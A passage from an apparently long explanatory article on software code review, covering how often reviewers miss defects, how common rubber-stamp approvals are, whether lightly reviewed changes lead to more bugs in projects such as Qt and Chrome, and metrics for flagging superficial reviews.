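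Porter's team had no planted defects, so they could not calculate a miss rate directly. They considered estimating the total number of defects from the overlap between reviewers. Suppose one reviewer finds six defects and another finds four, including two of the first reviewer's six. The second reviewer has then caught a third of the first reviewer's defects. If the second reviewer also caught a third of all defects, the total is 12. At Lucent, however, reviewers often found no defects in common, and the method then fails because it requires dividing by zero.

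The lack of overlap suggests that each reviewer missed defects that a colleague could see, which makes it puzzling that four reviewers did no better than two. Porter and colleagues noticed that larger teams rejected more of the reported issues at their meetings, and suspected that some of those issues were real defects. Pull requests don't have such a meeting, so the result for four reviewers may not apply to them.

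The experiments with planted defects allow a rough estimate of what a second approver adds. If two people from the same pool review a change separately, the chance that both miss a defect is the miss rate squared. A second reviewer therefore cuts the miss rate from 35 to 12 percent for the SQL injection, but only from 79 to 62 percent for the unchecked number, which four reviewers would still all miss 39 percent of the time. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) reached a similar conclusion in a study of security reviews of web applications. According to Braz and colleagues' summary of that study, finding a vulnerability can take several reviewers, which may make manual review too expensive to be practical.

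This calculation assumes that the second person reads the change as carefully as if nobody else had reviewed it. A second reviewer who rubber-stamps the change does not lower the miss rate. Lucent's reviewers prepared individually and recorded their own reading times and suspected defects before the meeting. A second approver on GitHub can see that a colleague has already approved the change, and may read less carefully as a result.

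### Most findings concern maintainability

The planted defects all made the program behave wrongly or exposed it to attack, but most of the defects reviewers find in ordinary code do neither. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75 percent were what they call evolvability defects, such as duplicated code or overlong methods, which make a program harder to understand or change but don't affect what it visibly does. The rest were functional defects, which affect how the program runs.

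The Lucent data show nearly the same split. Of the issues raised in the inspection meetings, 60 percent concerned readability or coding style, 18 percent were true defects and 22 percent were false alarms. Excluding the false alarms, 77 percent concerned maintainability. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite Siy and Votta for the same three percentages, but Siy and Votta both worked on the Lucent experiment and their figures appear to come from the same inspections, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) also concludes that most of the problems fixed during modern code review concern evolvability.

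These findings can still be valuable. In one experiment that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, developers took 28 percent longer to add features to a poorly structured program than to a better structured one that did the same things. Tests that run the program can't detect such problems. Fixing them benefits a product that a company will keep changing for ten years more than one it will soon abandon.

Maintainability problems made up 75 percent of the defects reviewers found, so a long list of comments is weak evidence that a reviewer checked whether the code works. If a review finds ten defects in these proportions, only two or three affect how the program runs. The figure doesn't show that reviewers are better at spotting maintainability problems than faulty behaviour, because code may contain more maintainability problems.

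### What a miss reveals about the reviewer

Suppose a team approves 100 changes, each with a flaw as hard to spot as the SQL injection in the vacation code. Twenty of the approvals are rubber stamps, which catch nothing, and the other 80 come from reviewers as attentive as the participants in the experiment. The attentive reviewers miss 35 percent of their flaws, or 28, which brings the total missed to 48. Rubber stamps account for only 42 percent of those, so a manager who treated every miss as proof of a rubber stamp would be wrong in most cases.

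A miss is even weaker evidence of a rubber stamp when the flaw is harder to find. If all 100 changes contained a flaw like the unchecked number, the attentive reviewers would miss 63 of their 80, and rubber stamps would account for 20 of the 83 misses. That is 24 percent, hardly more than the 20 percent the manager could have assumed before knowing about any miss. For the password in the log, which 32 of 33 reviewers overlooked without a hint, a miss would be almost no evidence of a rubber stamp.

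Repeated misses are stronger evidence of carelessness, but they can mislead too. If misses were independent, an attentive reviewer would overlook three SQL injections in a row only about 4 percent of the time. But a reviewer who has never heard of SQL injection may overlook all three even when reading carefully. To suspect carelessness, a manager would need to see the reviewer miss several kinds of defects, preferably kinds the reviewer has caught before.

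Even proof that a reviewer had read every line carefully would not show that the code was safe to merge. In the same example, the 80 attentive reviewers would approve 28 changes with the SQL injection still in them, or 63 with the unchecked number.

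## How common perfunctory approvals are, and why reviewers give them

The calculation above assumed that 20 of every 100 approvals were rubber stamps, but the real share could be much lower or higher. Researchers have tried to estimate it by surveying developers, counting approvals without comments, and reading old reviews by hand. In the counts, 38 to 65 percent of changes had no comments, though reviewers may have read many of those changes carefully. In one study, researchers read 100 reviews and judged 14 of them shallow, under a definition that also covers petty comments. Developers give many explanations for perfunctory approval, but researchers have tested few of them directly.

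### What experienced developers report

Doğan and Tüzün asked the 32 developers in their survey to rate, on a five-point scale, how often they encountered the LGTM review, their name for a rubber stamp. Fifteen gave it a 3 or higher, and 31 did so when asked how critical the problem was. Two other bad practices, reviews that drag on too long and authors who keep using the same reviewer, each got a frequency rating of 3 or higher from 21 developers.

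Fifteen out of 32 is 47 percent of the developers, but this figure can't show what percentage of approvals are perfunctory, because someone who chose 3 might see one perfunctory approval a day or one a month. Developers also can't watch their colleagues read. They may notice that a large change was approved within a minute, but otherwise they know for certain only how carefully they review code themselves.

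The respondents to Doğan and Tüzün's survey were not typical developers. The researchers contacted 47 people from their own network, and 19 of the 32 who answered worked for multinationals such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The researchers thought these developers would encounter bad practices less often than others, because their companies had rules and incentives against such practices. One respondent's employer considers perfunctory approvals when deciding promotions, and expects reviewers to approve only code they would be comfortable committing under their own names.

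Doğan and Tüzün found at least one bad practice in 72.2 percent of the reviews they analysed, but that figure leaves out LGTM reviews, so it isn't an estimate of rubber-stamping.

### Counting approvals without a comment

Tüzün later returned to the problem with two other colleagues in *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün, 2024). Because perfunctory reviews are hard to detect automatically, they divided pull requests from five large software projects by whether the reviews contained comments, which a program can check. They expected to find more perfunctory reviews in the group without comments.

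In 64.7 percent of the pull requests, the review contained no comments. When the researchers examined reviews by hand, they judged those without comments to be perfunctory 3.5 times as often as those with comments.

Graphite, which sells code review software, found fewer comment-free approvals in its data. Its *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review* reports that reviewers approved 46 percent of merged pull requests without writing anything. That figure covers pull requests merged by active developers since January 2023, and it is 49 percent when all developers are included. Reviewers directly approved another 36 percent with some text, but about half of those approvals contained only a few words, usually "LGTM", a thumbs-up or "thank you". These very short approvals were 19 percent of all merged pull requests, and adding them to the 46 percent gives the 65 percent in the title.

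The title overstates what the data show, because Graphite counted words and did not measure how closely anyone read the code. Graphite also sells review tools, so it benefits if customers believe that their reviews are poor. The description of the method is confusing, because it mentions selecting pull requests "without any reviews, comments, or change requests", which, taken literally, would include changes that nobody approved. Graphite's 65 percent may be close to the Bilkent study's 64.7 percent by coincidence, since Graphite's figure includes approvals with a word or two of text.

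The share of pull requests accepted without comment depends on whose comments are counted. Golzadeh, Decan and Mens (2019), in *On the Effect of Discussions on Pull Request Decisions*, collected about 183,000 pull requests from open-source projects that publish packages for the programming language Rust. Of the accepted pull requests, 62.4 percent had at least one comment, including comments from the pull request's author and automated accounts, and about 38 percent had none. The person who accepted the change had commented in only 42.6 percent of cases. In the other 57 percent, that person wrote nothing, though another reviewer may have.

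| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Golzadeh and colleagues | Accepted pull requests with no comment from anyone | 38% |
| Graphite | Merged pull requests approved with no comment, active developers only | 46% |
| Graphite | The same, all developers | 49% |
| Golzadeh and colleagues | Accepted pull requests with no comment from the person who accepted them | 57% |
| Gön and colleagues | Pull requests with comment-free reviews | 64.7% |

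Rejected pull requests in the Rust projects were more likely than accepted ones to have comments (72.5 percent). One would expect this even if every reviewer were careful, because reviewers need to explain a rejection but not an acceptance.

### How many silent approvals are perfunctory?

The ratio found by Gön and colleagues makes it possible to calculate what share of all perfunctory approvals are comment-free, if the same ratio holds across all the pull requests. Comment-free reviews are 64.7 percent of the total and commented ones are 35.3 percent. Each comment-free review is 3.5 times as likely to be perfunctory, so the share is:

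(0.647 × 3.5) ÷ (0.647 × 3.5 + 0.353) = 0.865

About 87 percent of perfunctory approvals would have no comments. This figure doesn't depend on how common such approvals are, because their rate cancels out of the formula.

A team that flagged every approval without a comment could flag many proper reviews along with the rubber stamps. Suppose the team has 1,000 pull requests in these proportions, so that 647 are approved without a comment. If 5 percent of the commented reviews are perfunctory, and the rate among comment-free reviews is 3.5 times as high, then 17.5 percent of the 647, or about 113, are perfunctory. Flagging all 647 would catch those 113, but it would also flag about 534 reviews that were done properly.

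The ratio alone can't tell the team how bad this problem is, because it fits many different rates:

| Perfunctory among commented reviews | Perfunctory among comment-free reviews | Perfunctory among all reviews | Flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 5% | 93% |
| 5% | 17.5% | 13% | 82.5% |
| 10% | 35% | 26% | 65% |
| 20% | 70% | 52% | 30% |

Most flags would be correct only if more than 14 percent of commented reviews and more than 37 percent of all reviews were perfunctory.

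The 87 percent is also less impressive given how common comment-free reviews are. Even if comments had nothing to do with thoroughness, comment-free reviews would contain 64.7 percent of the perfunctory ones, because they are 64.7 percent of all reviews. In the example with a rate of 5 percent, a manager who knows nothing about a review should think it 13 percent likely to be perfunctory. That probability rises to only 17.5 percent if the manager learns that the review has no comments, but falls to 5 percent if it has some. The second change is larger in relative terms, so the presence of a comment is stronger evidence than its absence.

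These figures assume that the 3.5 is accurate, but it may be too high. The platform doesn't record what a reviewer read, so a person judging an old review by hand can't check this any more than a program can. If the judge treats silence as a sign of carelessness, comment-free reviews will look worse than they were. If the true ratio were 2, comment-free reviews would contain 79 percent of the perfunctory ones, and the flags would be wrong even more often for any given rate of perfunctory reviews among those with comments.

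### Late commits and reopened issues

Gön's team also found that pull requests with comment-free reviews tended to have more late commits, which authors add after the reviewer has approved, a statistically significant difference. This may be because some reviewers approve without reading, before the author has finished. But a reviewer who trusts the author might also read the change carefully, approve it and leave the author to tidy up.

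The researchers found no significant difference in how often the associated issues were reopened. Developers reopen an issue, which is an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks, when they find that a change didn't resolve it. If perfunctory approvals let bad fixes through, issues might be reopened more often after reviews without comments.

The result doesn't show that perfunctory approvals are harmless, because most comment-free reviews may be careful. Suppose developers reopen 4 percent of issues after a careful review and 8 percent after a perfunctory one. With the 5 percent rate from the example, they would reopen 4.7 percent of issues after comment-free reviews and 4.2 percent after commented ones. A study would need roughly 27,000 pull requests of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

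### A hand check at OpenStack

Chouchen, Ouni and colleagues (2021) reported an absolute rate in *Anti-patterns in Modern Code Review*. They randomly selected 100 reviews, dated from November 2011 to July 2019, from OpenStack, a large open-source project for running cloud computing services. Three researchers separately checked the discussion and code in each review for five kinds of bad practice, spending 5 to 25 minutes on each inspection.

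They found 14 shallow reviews and agreed well on this category, with a kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures how far judges agree beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. They also found 32 reviews with low participation, a category that includes changes with no other reviewer, few or short comments, or slow feedback.

The 14 percent is close to the 13 percent in the second row of the table above, but the two figures measure different things. Chouchen's team called a review shallow if its comments were irrelevant or focused on minor matters such as variable names and spacing, or if a complex change had no comments on particular lines. A review could therefore count as shallow when the reviewer read every line and complained only about spacing, whether or not it ended in approval.

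Unlike a plain count of silent approvals, the OpenStack definition takes account of the code. This is an advantage because silence about a complex change is more suspicious than silence about a corrected typo. But the sample was small. Finding 14 shallow reviews in 100 is consistent with a true rate in OpenStack of anywhere from about 8 to 22 percent, and other projects may differ.

### Unfamiliar code and too little time

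Doğan and Tüzün list three possible causes of LGTM reviews, drawn from their survey, three follow-up interviews and earlier writing about code review. The reviewer may not know the code, may be too busy, or may not pay attention. The last is hardly a cause, since it restates the definition. In the other two cases, the organization's rules oblige the reviewer to respond. Clicking "Approve" is an obvious way out for someone who can't decline a review and can't do it properly.

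Some measurements support the idea that unfamiliar code leads to worse reviews. At Microsoft, as described earlier, authors found fewer of the comments useful when a reviewer was new to that part of the code. Chouchen and colleagues cite a study by Ebert and colleagues (2019), which found that unfamiliar code and missing explanations of the change were what mainly confused reviewers. Chouchen and colleagues found signs of confusion in 21 of the 100 reviews in their own sample.

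A confused reviewer may still be careful, though. Chouchen's team identified confused reviewers by the questions they asked and the doubts they expressed, and asking why a change is necessary is part of a reviewer's job. Reviewers who are just as confused but too embarrassed or too busy to ask are more worrying, because their approvals look like any others. These studies show that unfamiliar code makes reviewing harder, but not how often reviewers respond by giving up.

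Poorly explained changes may contribute to perfunctory approvals. Thongtanunam and colleagues (2017), cited by Chouchen's team, found that the length of a change's description was related to how likely the change was to attract poor participation or discussion. Doğan and Tüzün found that about a third of the merged changes in their eight projects lacked a proper explanation or a link to the relevant issue. Without either, a reviewer has to work out what the code is meant to do before judging whether it does so.

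The evidence on workload is less direct. According to Chouchen's summary, Baysal and colleagues (2016) found that a reviewer's workload and previous history were among the factors affecting the review process. But that could mean that busy reviewers reply late or turn down more changes, rather than that they read less carefully. The claim that busy reviewers approve without looking is based mainly on what practitioners say.

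Very large changes make the shortage of time worse. One of Doğan and Tüzün's respondents wrote that the larger a change is, the less attention reviewers give it. They also quote a Microsoft developer from another study, who described large changes as an "incomprehensible mess" to which a reviewer can add nothing, because the author ends up explaining the code and the reviewer parrots it back.

Doğan and Tüzün's own data provide slight evidence that these developers are right. Reviews with more than three rounds between author and reviewer became more common as changes grew to 1,000 lines, as expected when there is more to discuss. Above 1,000 lines, they became less common in five of the eight projects. Doğan and Tüzün suggest that problems may be harder to find in very large changes. Reviewers might also give up on them, but some of the largest changes could consist of moved or generated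 files that need little discussion. Comparing changes of the same size with and without such files would help distinguish these explanations.

### Waiting authors and habitual reviewers

An author who can't merge a change without an approval has a reason to hurry the reviewer. About 24 percent of the reviews in the eight projects Doğan and Tüzün studied took more than two days. They also cite a survey of 911 developers at Microsoft, in which getting feedback in time was the biggest challenge. One developer described sending a reminder after about a day, then going to the reviewer's office half a day later and knocking on the door.

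A post on Microsoft's developer blog, quoted by Doğan and Tüzün, warns that an approval helps nobody if the reviewer gave it only because the author kept saying "I'm blocked by your review". Such pressure plausibly explains some rubber stamps, but researchers have measured only the waiting and the frustration with it. A reminder might make a reviewer approve a change without reading it, or it might make them read a change they had forgotten. To find out which is more common, researchers would need to compare reviews before and after authors started sending reminders, and measure how well the reviewers examined the code.

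Friendship may have a similar effect to pressure. The guidelines of Qt, an open-source toolkit for building applications, tell reviewers not to approve a change just because it would be convenient for a colleague across the corridor. Doğan and Tüzün also cite German and colleagues' study of fairness at OpenStack, which found that some developers looked out for their friends rather than for the project.

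Doğan and Tüzün measured how often code authors relied on the same reviewer. They called a reviewer an author's "review buddy" if that person had reviewed at least half of the author's changes, and considered only authors with at least 50 contributions. On the four projects that used Gerrit, 150 of 492 such authors (30.5 percent) had a review buddy. The share ranged from 18 percent at Qt to 40 percent at Eclipse, which makes programming tools. On the four GitHub projects, only 3 of 59 authors had one.

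These figures show who reviews whose work but don't measure how well they review it. An author may keep returning to the same person because that person approves everything, or because nobody else understands the code. Microsoft's data on familiarity suggest that a regular reviewer could be better than a newcomer. But relying on the same reviewer keeps knowledge of the code with two people, so a team might want to rotate reviewers even if its habitual pairs are thorough. It should expect some less useful comments while the new reviewers learn the code.

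### Relying on another check

When several people must approve a change, each may assume that someone else has read it. Graphite found that 8.4 percent of merged pull requests had more than one approver and no comments from any of them, which is about 18 percent of all the comment-free approvals it counted. Some of these reviewers may have relied on one another, but several careful people could also have read a simple change and found nothing to say. The count alone cannot distinguish these cases.

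An experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) offers better evidence that an earlier review changes where people look. In it, 29 developers carried out 72 reviews, some starting from a review that a tool had written. Reviewers who received one mostly concentrated on the places in the code that it pointed out, while those who started from scratch varied a good deal in where they commented. On average, reviewers kept 89 percent of the issues that ChatGPT Plus had raised.

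Many of the issues may have been real, so keeping most of them doesn't necessarily show blind trust. The concentration on the same places is more worrying, because a second reviewer who looks mainly where the first one did is likely to miss the same defects. The second approval then adds less than the previous section's calculation for independent reviewers would suggest. But a colleague's bare approval gives no locations to look at, so its effect could be weaker or stronger than that of the written list of problems used in the experiment. The experiment by Spadini and colleagues, described earlier, also suggests that a colleague's comment doesn't always narrow what people notice.

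Reviewers might also rely on automated tests. If a project blocks every merge until the tests pass, a reviewer may see that they have passed, assume the code works, and check only its style, or nothing at all. This is plausible, but it is not among the causes that Doğan and Tüzün collected from practitioners, and none of the studies described here measured it. In the online shop, a test could confirm that an order of exactly £50 now gets free delivery. A reviewer who relied on that test would be right about the calculation, but the test would still pass if the false sentence remained on the basket page.

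## Whether lightly reviewed changes cause more defects later

Researchers have found that code reviewers hardly looked at needed more fixes after release in some open-source projects' releases, as we would expect if perfunctory approvals let bugs through. But the result varies between analyses, even of the same data. It also doesn't show that light review caused the extra bugs, because code that gets little attention from reviewers may be buggier for other reasons.

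### Measuring review in Qt, VTK and ITK

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied Qt, an application toolkit, along with VTK, which draws three-dimensional graphics, and ITK, which analyses images. All three projects used Gerrit, which copies each review's identifier into the message of the merged commit, and the researchers used these identifiers to match commits to reviews. They had also hoped to study Android and LibreOffice, but could match only 2 percent of the changes in Android and 14 percent in LibreOffice.

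They treated each directory of source code as a component and counted each component's post-release defects for two releases of Qt and one each of VTK and ITK. A post-release defect was a bug with a fix recorded in the six months after the release. They found the fixes by searching commit messages for a bug number near a word such as "fix" or "defect".

They then calculated each component's review coverage, the share of its changes that had a review. Coverage says nothing about how well anyone reviewed the changes, so they added three measures of review participation, or how much reviewers engaged with the code:

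- **Self-approved:** the share of changes that only the author approved.
- **Hastily reviewed:** the share approved at a pace above 200 lines an hour, the limit from Kemerer and Paulk's work.
- **No discussion:** the share approved without a comment from another member of the team. Comments from automated tools didn't count.

McIntosh's team estimated the pace of a review by dividing the size of the change by the time between upload and approval. A 400-line change approved after 90 minutes therefore counts as hasty, but the same change approved after four hours does not, even if the reviewer spent nearly all of that time on something else. As a result, the measure misses many quick readings but rarely misclassifies a slow one. Lowering the limit to 100 lines an hour made little difference to the results.

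Large components that change often tend to have more bugs however well people review them, so the researchers used regression to account for this. Besides size, they considered complexity, the number of bugs fixed before the release, the amount of recent change, and the number of minor authors, who had each written less than 5 percent of a component's changes. They left out measures that overlapped heavily with others or didn't significantly improve the model.

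### What the first study found

Components with higher coverage had fewer post-release defects in all four models, but coverage significantly improved the model for only two of the releases, Qt 5.0 and VTK 5.10.

McIntosh's team point out that 87 percent of the defective components in Qt 5.0 had full review coverage, but so did 90 percent of all components in that release. Fully reviewed components had post-release defects less often, at 18 percent (222 of 1,201) against 23 percent for the rest (32 of 138). In Qt 5.1, the figures were 11 percent and 35 percent.

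The raw difference was much larger in Qt 5.1, but review coverage did not improve the model for that release. A likely reason is that another measure, such as the number of minor authors, already accounted for most of the difference. Components with many occasional contributors may have had both more unreviewed changes and more bugs.

To study participation, the researchers compared only components with full review coverage, so that missing reviews couldn't be mistaken for poor ones. Only 8 of VTK's 170 components qualified, too few to analyse. In the other three releases, components with more undiscussed changes had significantly more defects. Self-approval was significantly linked to defects only in Qt 5.0, and hasty review only in Qt 5.1.

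McIntosh's team expressed the size of these effects by using the models to predict the number of defects in a typical component, with every other measure set to its median. They rounded every positive prediction up to the next whole number, so a prediction of 0.1 defects became one defect. The last column of the table gives the unrounded predictions.

| Measure | Release | Share of the component's changes | Defects reported | Model's prediction |
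|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-approved | Qt 5.0 | 84% or more | 5 | More than 4 |
| No discussion | Qt 5.0 | Above 90% | At least 3 | More than 2 |
| No discussion | Qt 5.0 and 5.1 | Above 71% | At least 2 | More than 1 |
| Self-approved | Qt 5.0 | 16% | 1 | More than 0 |
| No discussion | Qt 5.1 | 13% | 1 | More than 0 |
| Hastily reviewed | Qt 5.1 | 10% | 1 | More than 0 |

The rounding matters most in the bottom three rows. McIntosh's team write that Qt components "quickly become defect-prone" as participation falls, but these rows show only where the prediction rises above zero. The coverage results have the same weakness. A typical Qt 5.0 component supposedly has at least one defect once coverage drops below 60 percent, but the actual prediction could be a small fraction of a defect.

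The study's best-known figure, up to five additional defects, comes from self-approved changes. No second person approved those changes, so the figure is evidence about skipping ordinary review, not about rubber-stamping. The results for undiscussed changes are more relevant, and their predicted effect is smaller. However, these changes include both rubber stamps and careful reviews in which the reviewer had nothing to say.

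### A second team with the same data

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues followed up with *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (2016), which allowed for curved relationships between review and defects and added measures of reviewers' expertise. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues obtained the Qt data from McIntosh and repeated the analysis in *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?* (2020). They followed the published steps but had to decide for themselves which overlapping measures to drop.

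The table shows which review measures were significant in the two Qt releases. The results for 2016 are as Krutauz's team report them.

| Measure | McIntosh, 2014 | McIntosh, 2016 | Krutauz, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-approved | Qt 5.0 only | Qt 5.0 only | Qt 5.0 only |
| Hastily reviewed | Qt 5.1 only | Qt 5.1 only | Neither |
| No discussion | Both | Neither | Both |
| No main contributor wrote or approved the change | Not measured | Both | Qt 5.0 only |

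The result for self-approval was the same in every study. Results for the other measures changed with the analysis, even though the software and its bugs were the same. Lack of discussion, the measure closest to rubber-stamping, was significant in the first and third studies but not in the second.

Krutauz and colleagues also found that adding the review measures to their models hardly improved the predictions of defects. For Qt 5.1, the model accounted for 66 percent of the variation in defects with the review measures and 64 percent without them. For Qt 5.0, the figures were 62 and 61 percent.

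Although the two teams disagree somewhat on this point, both found that earlier bugs and the number of authors were better guides to future bugs than review measures were. In the 2014 study, removing the number of earlier bugs from the Qt 5.0 participation model worsened its score for fit by 68 points. Removing self-approval worsened it by 11 points, and removing lack of discussion by 4. When Krutauz's team discussed their results with McIntosh, he said he didn't believe review measures could outweigh the traditional ones.

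McIntosh and colleagues called their findings "strong empirical evidence" for policies that take review coverage and participation into account, but Krutauz and colleagues concluded from their replication that the influence of review measures was too unstable to confirm. The replication did not retest coverage, so it doesn't affect the earlier result on unreviewed changes.

To see whether the Qt results held elsewhere, Krutauz's team analysed six releases of Google's Chrome browser, whose developers must have every change reviewed. Removing the review measures reduced the models' fit by at most two percentage points, and didn't reduce it at all in four of the six releases. Hasty review was significant in three releases. The most consistent review measure was the number of changes that no main contributor had written or approved, which was significant in five. This suggests that who reviews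 the code may matter more than how long the review takes. The team couldn't test lack of discussion in Chrome because it overlapped too closely with other measures, so they left it out of every model.

Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016), in *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review*, looked for the same pattern at Sony Mobile and found no relationship between past review coverage or participation and defects. McIntosh also worked on that study, so the difference in results between companies isn't simply a disagreement between rival research teams.

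### Direct and indirect links

Krutauz's team suspected that regression was poorly suited to measures that overlap so much, so they also used Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which arrows join measures that remain related after accounting for the others. If an arrow runs directly from a measure to defects, that measure adds information about defects that the others don't; otherwise, it can be related to defects only through other measures.

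In the network for both projects combined, the arrows to defects came from earlier bugs, minor authors and component size, and none came from a review measure. But in the networks for Qt 5.0 and for the two Qt releases together, undiscussed changes had a direct arrow to defects, as did earlier bugs. The researchers' summary that review has no direct relation to defects is therefore too strong for Qt.

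In Qt 5.0, the chance of a post-release defect was 5.6 percent for components with no undiscussed changes and 42.3 percent for those with two or more. This comparison groups components by the number of undiscussed changes, whereas McIntosh's team used shares in 2014. A component with 80 changes will probably have at least two undiscussed ones even if its reviewers discuss most changes, and any of the 80 could have introduced a bug.

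Comparing review counts with defect rates can wrongly suggest that reviews cause bugs. In Chrome 39, components with fewer than 10 reviews had an 18.3 percent chance of a defect, while those with 36 or more had a 69.8 percent chance. Frequent changes to a component lead to both more reviews and more bugs.

### Biases that hide an effect and biases that create one

Regression can't remove the influence of things that researchers didn't measure, and some of these would make light review look safer than it is.

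Reviewers may discuss risky code more, which can make discussed changes look more bug-prone even when discussion prevents bugs. Suppose a team makes 1,000 risky changes and 1,000 routine ones. Without discussion, 10 percent of the risky changes and 2 percent of the routine ones would introduce a bug, and discussion halves both rates. If the team discusses 80 percent of the risky changes and 20 percent of the routine ones, 4.2 percent of the discussed changes introduce a bug, compared with 3.6 percent of the undiscussed ones.

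| | Discussed changes | Bugs | Undiscussed changes | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 800 | 40 | 200 | 20 |
| Routine | 200 | 2 | 800 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 42 | 1,000 | 36 |

In this example, discussion prevents half the bugs, but the discussed changes still have more bugs than the undiscussed ones. A researcher who couldn't tell risky changes from routine ones would conclude that discussion was useless or harmful.

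Author experience can hide an effect of light review in the same way. If reviewers trust experienced authors and comment little on their changes, the changes without discussion will come disproportionately from the people who make the fewest mistakes. Careless approval could be letting more of their bugs through than careful review would, and their code might still have fewer defects than a newcomer's.

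Deadlines work in the opposite direction. An author who is short of time writes worse code, and a reviewer on the same team has less time to discuss it. Suppose discussion prevents no bugs, and a team makes 1,000 rushed changes, 10 percent of which introduce a bug, and 1,000 unrushed changes, 2 percent of which do. If the team discusses 20 percent of the rushed changes and 80 percent of the unrushed ones, 8.4 percent of the undiscussed changes will have a bug, compared with 3.6 percent of the discussed ones. Light review would appear to more than double the risk of a bug, even though it had no effect.

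Neglect could also create a false link between light review and defects, and Qt shows signs of this. Several components that kept Qt 5 compatible with older programs had more than 90 percent of their changes approved without discussion. McIntosh's team suggest that developers had turned their attention to newer features. If so, they may also have tested the old components less. In Qt's serial port component, no more than 10 percent of changes were reviewed. Its development began before Qt adopted Gerrit, and many of its basic features entered through an incubation area with lax rules. This new, experimental code might have had many bugs even with good reviewers.

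The number of known defects also depends on users and record-keeping, because McIntosh's team could count a bug only if somebody noticed it, fixed it and described the fix in a recognizable way. A neglected component with few users may have bugs that nobody reports, which would hide the harm from poor reviews. The same would happen if teams that discuss changes carefully also record their bug fixes carefully. But if a popular component has an overworked team, its many users will report more bugs while its reviewers say less, which would make light review seem to cause defects even if it didn't.

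Researchers use regression to compare components with the same number of earlier bugs, because some code is persistently hard to get right. But if a component has had years of perfunctory approvals, those approvals may have caused some of its earlier bugs, and holding that number fixed removes part of the harm the researchers are trying to measure. In their combined network, Krutauz and colleagues found that components with more undiscussed changes tended to have more earlier bugs. The data cannot show which came first, and the researchers say they did not attempt to establish causes.

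### Studying individual changes

Comparing whole components also doesn't show which changes caused the bugs. A component with many undiscussed changes may have more bugs, but those bugs may have come from the changes that people did discuss. Studies of individual changes avoid this problem. *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells* (Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, 2019) reports that Bavota and Russo found that changes with few reviewers were more likely to introduce new defects. This finding addresses the question more directly, but teams choose how many people review each change, and deadlines or trust in the author may influence that choice.

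Pascarella's own team measured six code smells in each file as it was first submitted and again after review, across 21,879 reviews in seven Java projects. Code smells are signs of poor design, such as a class (a unit of Java code) that does too many unrelated things. Because the team compared each file with itself, a file that was already bad before review couldn't make the review look ineffective.

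Reviews with more activity and participation were more likely to reduce the severity of a smell. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between components, but it has two limits. First, smells indicate poor design, which is not the same as a bug. Second, a review counted as a success if at least one smell in a file became less severe, even if another became worse. Active reviews usually involve more rewriting, which gives every measurement more chances to improve or worsen.

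### If most comments aren't about bugs

A sceptic could argue that light review does little harm, because about three quarters of the defects reviewers find are maintainability problems. A team that stopped reading carefully would then mostly lose suggestions about structure and style.

But the remaining quarter can include serious bugs, and reviewers can improve code in ways their comments don't mention. Pascarella and colleagues read 365 cases in which a code smell became less severe during a review. In 95 percent of them, the improvement was a side effect of changes that reviewers had requested for unrelated reasons. Something similar could happen with bugs, though Pascarella's team didn't measure this. For example, a reviewer might ask the author to simplify a confusing function, and the author might notice a mistake while rewriting it.

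The sceptic has a stronger case that the effect is small. The experiments with planted defects showed that even attentive reviewers miss many bugs. Testing before release removes some of the bugs that reviewers miss. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes contain a functional bug, careful reviewers catch half of these, and testing catches 80 percent of the rest. Two bugs per 100 changes would then reach users, compared with four if every approval were a rubber stamp.

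Under these assumptions, a component with 20 changes would have 0.4 more defects on average if none of its changes were reviewed carefully. A difference that small is hard to detect when most components have no known defects, as was the case for 81 percent of them in Qt 5.0. This may partly explain why the results from Qt and Chrome are so unstable, and why Gön's team found no significant difference in reopened issues. By comparison, an increase of five defects in a typical component seems too large for review alone to explain.

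An experiment could separate the effect of review from the biases. A team might randomly assign some of its ordinary changes to a second reviewer with an hour set aside to read them, then count the bugs it later traces to each group. If the rates in the example were right and all the existing approvals were rubber stamps, the team would need about 1,100 changes in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If only a fifth were rubber stamps, and the second reviewer added nothing to the careful reviews, it would need about 21,000 in each group.

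## Metrics that flag superficial reviews, and their errors

A manager can look for rubber stamps without rereading the code by calculating metrics from the platform's records. These metrics reliably flag some changes that nobody except the author reviewed, but they are poor at flagging careless reviews because they measure how much the reviewer wrote or how long the author waited. The time the reviewer had the change on screen is a better measure. Meta records this, as does SmartBear's review tool, but GitHub's review record does not include it.

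Researchers haven't settled on a standard set of measures. *Can We Benchmark Code Review Studies?* (Wang, Ueda and colleagues, 2019) identified 457 metrics in 112 papers and concluded that the field was not ready for a common benchmark. A team could calculate the seven metrics below from its review records and commit history.

| Metric | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed or self-approved changes | Merged changes with no reviewer except the author ÷ all merged changes | Zero, if the team requires review |
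| Comment-free approvals | Approvals with no written remark ÷ all approvals | None agreed |
| Comment density | 1,000 × reviewers' comments ÷ changed lines | None agreed |
| Implied reading speed | Changed lines ÷ hours from request to approval | 200 lines an hour, or 400 to 500 on Cisco's figures |
| Approvals per day | One reviewer's approvals ÷ working days | Depends on the size of the changes |
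| Late commits | Changes with a commit after the last approval ÷ all merged changes | Any late commit |
| Reviewer concentration | One reviewer's share of an author's changes | Half, for authors with at least 50 contributions |

### Changes that nobody else reviewed

Doğan and Tüzün count a merged change as lacking review if it has no review or if its only reviewer is its author, a rule that a program can apply without judgement. By this rule, 71,629 of 202,708 changes on Gerrit (35.3 percent) and 8,057 of 23,584 on GitHub (34.2 percent) lacked review.

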